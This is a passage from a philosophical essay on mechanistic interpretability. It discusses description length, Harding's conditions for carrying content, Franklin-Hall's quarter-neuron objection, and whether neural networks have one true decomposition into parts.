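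A more flexible language could start with the single list and define separate lists for colours and shapes once doing so saved bits. The definition would probably take far less than 18,432 bits, so the six features would again give the shorter description. For any two general-purpose programming languages, the lengths of the shortest descriptions of the same thing differ by at most a fixed amount, because one can always add a program that translates between the languages. This limits the effect of the choice of language, but it can still determine which of two decompositions is shorter if their lengths differ by less than the length of the translator. Also, no procedure can find the shortest description in every case.

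The required precision also matters. Larger dictionaries reconstruct activations more accurately, but a small dictionary gives a shorter description if the user can tolerate more error. Otherwise, the user has to add corrections or choose a larger dictionary. Ayonrinde and Jaburi cite Dmitry Vaintrob's slogan that one can interpret a neural network only "at a given scale of precision", and add that researchers also have to choose how to measure precision.

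Even at a fixed precision, how long a description needs to be depends on the reader. Sharkey and colleagues mention a small transformer that learned modular addition, the arithmetic of clocks, in which 9 + 5 = 2. It uses a Fourier transform, which in effect represents numbers as positions on circles and adds them by rotating. A mathematician can describe this in a sentence, but someone who knows only how to add digits and carry would need a long explanation. Ayonrinde and Jaburi conclude that the best explanation depends partly on the concepts its readers already have. They also raise the possibility of alien concepts, which a network relies on but people could never understand. A description that used such concepts might be very short but useless to us.

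### Carrying content

Interpretability researchers often take a network's basic components to be features, meaning internal things that represent something. In *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy*, Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues (2025) point out that researchers use "feature" both for something inside the model, such as a direction, and for the property it represents, such as being a curve. Philosophers call the internal thing the vehicle of a representation and the property its content. Iwan Williams argued in 2024 that researchers use the word inconsistently because they confuse the two.

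The distinction between vehicle and content separates two kinds of disagreement about the curve detectors. The hypothesis that they respond to clocks changes the content but keeps the same ten neurons as the vehicles. Fel and colleagues accept that the content has to do with curves, but they think the vehicle is a continuous structure that the ten neurons sample. The neurons' response to drawn arcs without clocks is good evidence against the clock hypothesis but is irrelevant to Fel and colleagues' proposal.

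If components are vehicles, researchers need a test for when something carries content. Ayonrinde and Jaburi adapt three conditions from the philosopher Jacqueline Harding:

- **Information.** The activations correlate with the property well enough that someone could train a probe to read it from them.
- **Use.** Removing this information makes the network worse at its task.
- **Misrepresentation.** Copying in activations from another input can make the network treat the present input as if it had the property.

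The Texas features in the Dallas example do well on these conditions, since replacing them with California features changed the answer to "Sacramento". The nearly constant neurons fail the information condition for the identity of the capital. In the toy network, h₁ carries perfect information about x but fails the condition about use, because the output doesn't depend on it. The conditions therefore exclude constant signals and unused information, but they don't exclude the direction halfway between h₁ and h₂. That direction carries the number, removing it reduces the output to 0, and patching it changes the output.

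A component also doesn't have to carry content. Bushnaq and colleagues found a query piece for attending to recent tokens. It is nearly always in use, so it may carry little information about the text, but its operation is clear. A heart valve is also a component, even though it doesn't represent anything. Carrying content is therefore at most a mark of one kind of component.

Even for the curve detectors, the experiments don't fully determine what they represent. Williams and colleagues ask what makes it true that something represents cats rather than cat-shaped things. The curve detectors also respond slightly to short lines perpendicular to the curve. These responses are correct if the detectors represent fur or wheel spokes as well as curves, but errors if they represent only curves. A probe can show the correlation, but not which description determines what counts as an error.

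### Franklin-Hall's quarter-neurons

Franklin-Hall (2016), in *New Mechanistic Explanation and the Need for Explanatory Constraints*, argues that mechanists never say how to divide a system into the right parts. A textbook explanation of how a nerve cell passes on a signal describes receptors, channels and ions. Franklin-Hall instead divides the cell into four large chunks. Incoming neurotransmitter changes the state of the first chunk, which changes the second, and so on until the last one releases neurotransmitter. This account is true and every step is causal, but it barely explains how the cell works.

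A 12-layer language model can be divided in the same way, into four blocks of three layers. These blocks do extremely well on the tests for real parts. Each block's output changes with the prompt, and corrupting it changes the answer. Copying the whole residual stream at the end of a block from the clean run into the corrupted one, at every token, restores the behaviour completely, because everything later is computed from that stream. Few proposed circuits could match this result. The stream carries a lot of information that later layers use, so the blocks' outputs also meet Harding's conditions.

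Robustness doesn't help identify components, because any instrument that can measure a real part's properties can also measure those of a quarter-neuron. Franklin-Hall points out that an electron micrograph shows how dense the material is in different places, and scientists then decide where one part ends and another begins. Likewise, any method that reads activations will find something in a quarter-network, but the readings don't show where one component ends and another begins.

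Craver also requires that a part have stable properties and that it exist under normal conditions, not only in contrived experiments. The second requirement is useful for networks because it counts against Makelov and colleagues' direction in GPT-2's layer 8, which had most of its effect only through a route that the patch created. But it doesn't exclude quarter-networks, which exist in every ordinary run. Franklin-Hall tries to strengthen the first requirement by asking that a part's relevant properties be stable wherever the whole behaviour is stable. The quarter-neuron passes this too, because the only properties that count are those that contribute to the behaviour. One could reply that "doing the first quarter of the work" is not a proper property, but that requires an account of proper properties, which mechanists have not supplied.

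A shortest-description criterion has the best chance of rejecting the blocks. Predicting what a block of three layers will do with a new prompt requires nearly all the detail of its weights. A description of how early curve detectors combine into later ones is much shorter, and it predicts how the later ones will respond to new drawings. But a language with a single word for each block's function could make the description of the blocks even shorter, if its dictionary didn't count towards the length. If the dictionary does count, researchers have to agree on what they may assume without defining it. So this criterion answers Franklin-Hall only in part. It replaces the question of what makes a good part with the question of what makes a good vocabulary, though researchers can at least compare specific proposals for a vocabulary.

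Another reply is to let scientists decide what counts as a component, since each field has parts that its members accept as unproblematic. Franklin-Hall compares this to defining a species as whatever taxonomists call a species, which does not explain what taxonomists are tracking. This reply is not yet available in interpretability because, as Sharkey and colleagues note, researchers have no satisfactory formal definition of a feature and still disagree about how to divide networks into basic units.

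Franklin-Hall's charge largely succeeds, but the tests can still distinguish what contributes to a behaviour from mere side effects. In another of Franklin-Hall's examples, the membrane of a nerve cell vibrates slightly whenever neurotransmitter binds to it. Suppressing the vibration would not affect the signal, so experiments can identify it as a side effect. However, they can't show whether something that does contribute is one component, half of one or several together.

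### Whether a network has one true decomposition

Sharkey and colleagues write of carving networks "at their joints", which implies that networks have natural divisions. Their reason for wanting this is practical: networks may use concepts that nobody has thought of, and researchers who choose parts to suit a known purpose could miss them. For example, a set of parts chosen to detect familiar kinds of deception might not help detect an unfamiliar kind.

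Ayonrinde and Jaburi defend a stronger view, that trained networks contain explanations researchers can extract. They use the term "ur-explanation" for an idealized account of a network's behaviour in terms of the structures it has learned. A researcher's explanation is faithful if it gives the right output and its intermediate steps closely match the network's activations at every layer.

A longer version of *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) argues that such explanations exist and are unique by adapting the no-miracles argument from the philosophy of science. Relativity makes predictions accurate enough for satellite navigation to rely on, which would be a miracle if the theory were far from the truth. Neural networks also make accurate predictions about new cases, so their internal structures probably correspond, at least roughly, to structures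 in the world. By the same reasoning, if a researcher's explanation predicts the network's activations very well at each layer, and holds up when the researcher intervenes on them, it probably corresponds to the ur-explanation.

The first step gives a good reason to expect learned structure in a network that generalizes well, but not to think that the structure divides into parts in only one way. An approximately true theory can have several equally good formulations, and the argument's premises don't rule this out for networks.

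The second step also has a problem with base rates. Suppose one candidate explanation in a thousand is correct, and a test accepts the correct one and 1 percent of the others. The test will accept about 11 candidates, ten of them wrong, so a candidate that passes has only about a 9 percent chance of being right. One formal statement of the no-miracles argument ignored base rates. A later one accounts for them, but doing so requires an estimate of how many wrong explanations would also pass. In Méloux and colleagues' exclusive-or network, tens of thousands of circuit interpretations passed. In Korznikov and colleagues' artificial data, three kinds of autoencoder explained about 71 percent of the variation while recovering fewer than a tenth of the true features.

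Ayonrinde and Jaburi could fairly reply that 71 percent is too low to count as great success, and that these tests included no interventions. But explanations of large models are often no more successful. Sharkey and colleagues report that when researchers replaced some of GPT-4's activations with reconstructions from a dictionary of 16 million features, GPT-4 did only as well as a model trained with 10 percent of the computation. The longer version's example of faithful explanation is the transformer that does modular addition, a far simpler system than GPT-4.

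Perfect faithfulness would not identify the right parts either. A complete record of a network's calculations matches its activations exactly, and the longer version accepts that every network has this trivial explanation. The explanation is poor because it is neither short nor illuminating. Ayonrinde and Jaburi hold that what counts as a good explanation depends on the concepts and goals of the people who want it. They can still claim that all these explanations describe the same computation, but that does not imply that there is one correct list of parts.

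Hochstein traces many disputes about mechanisms to confusion between a mechanism in the world, a representation of it, and an explanation, which answers someone's question. A running network goes through the same sequence of states regardless of what anyone wants to know, but people have to choose how to divide up that sequence when they explain it.

Williams and colleagues go further and reject the assumption of "One True Decomposition". Biologists study ecosystems, organisms, organs, cells and molecules without asking which of these are the real parts of life. A neuron's firing is a single activity in one mechanism, but it also contains another mechanism, the opening and closing of ion channels. Which level matters most depends mainly on what researchers want to do. Someone trying to control a model's output may need different parts from someone trying to understand how it generalizes.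 On this view, feature splitting isn't necessarily a problem, because a broad feature for base64 and narrower ones for its letters and digits can suit different purposes.

This is convincing when one decomposition is finer than another, but not every disagreement is of this kind. Philosophers usually say that several explanations can be right because they serve different purposes or simplify in different ways. Méloux and colleagues held both of these fixed and still found conflicting explanations. Sparse autoencoders trained for the same purpose with the same settings also learn different features when only their random starting weights differ. Pluralism may make such disagreements less worrying, but differences in purpose can't explain them.

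Pluralists can still call a decomposition wrong. Williams and colleagues want researchers to judge decompositions by how well they support causal understanding, prediction and intervention, and a decomposition can fail at all three. For example, an account of nerve cells in which the membrane's vibration helps pass on the signal would be wrong for any purpose that depends on the causes. It is harder to judge a decomposition that works for one purpose and misleads for another. Makelov and colleagues' direction in GPT-2, for instance, is of some use for steering the model but misleading about what happens in an ordinary run. Pluralists therefore have to judge what researchers claim about a part separately from what they use it for. Whether a claim about an ordinary run is true depends on how the network behaves, not on the researchers' purpose.

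How much freedom the purpose leaves in choosing parts also depends on the system. Predicting temperatures in Simon's building over short periods is a good reason to treat the rooms as the parts, but if all the couplings were equal, the same purpose would leave several choices. Networks may differ in the same way, and a single network may have clear divisions for some behaviours and none for others. Peng and colleagues' theorem gives conditions under which only one dictionary is both as small and as sparse as possible. Researchers can test whether a layer meets those conditions, but the theorem doesn't cover other standards for choosing a dictionary.

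Pluralists have the most trouble with two decompositions that serve the same purpose equally well but describe different steps, such as the counting and position accounts of the exclusive-or network. If the two accounts predict different results for some intervention, they cannot both be correct, and researchers should do the experiment. If no possible intervention could distinguish them, someone who believes in one true decomposition has nothing more to discover either.
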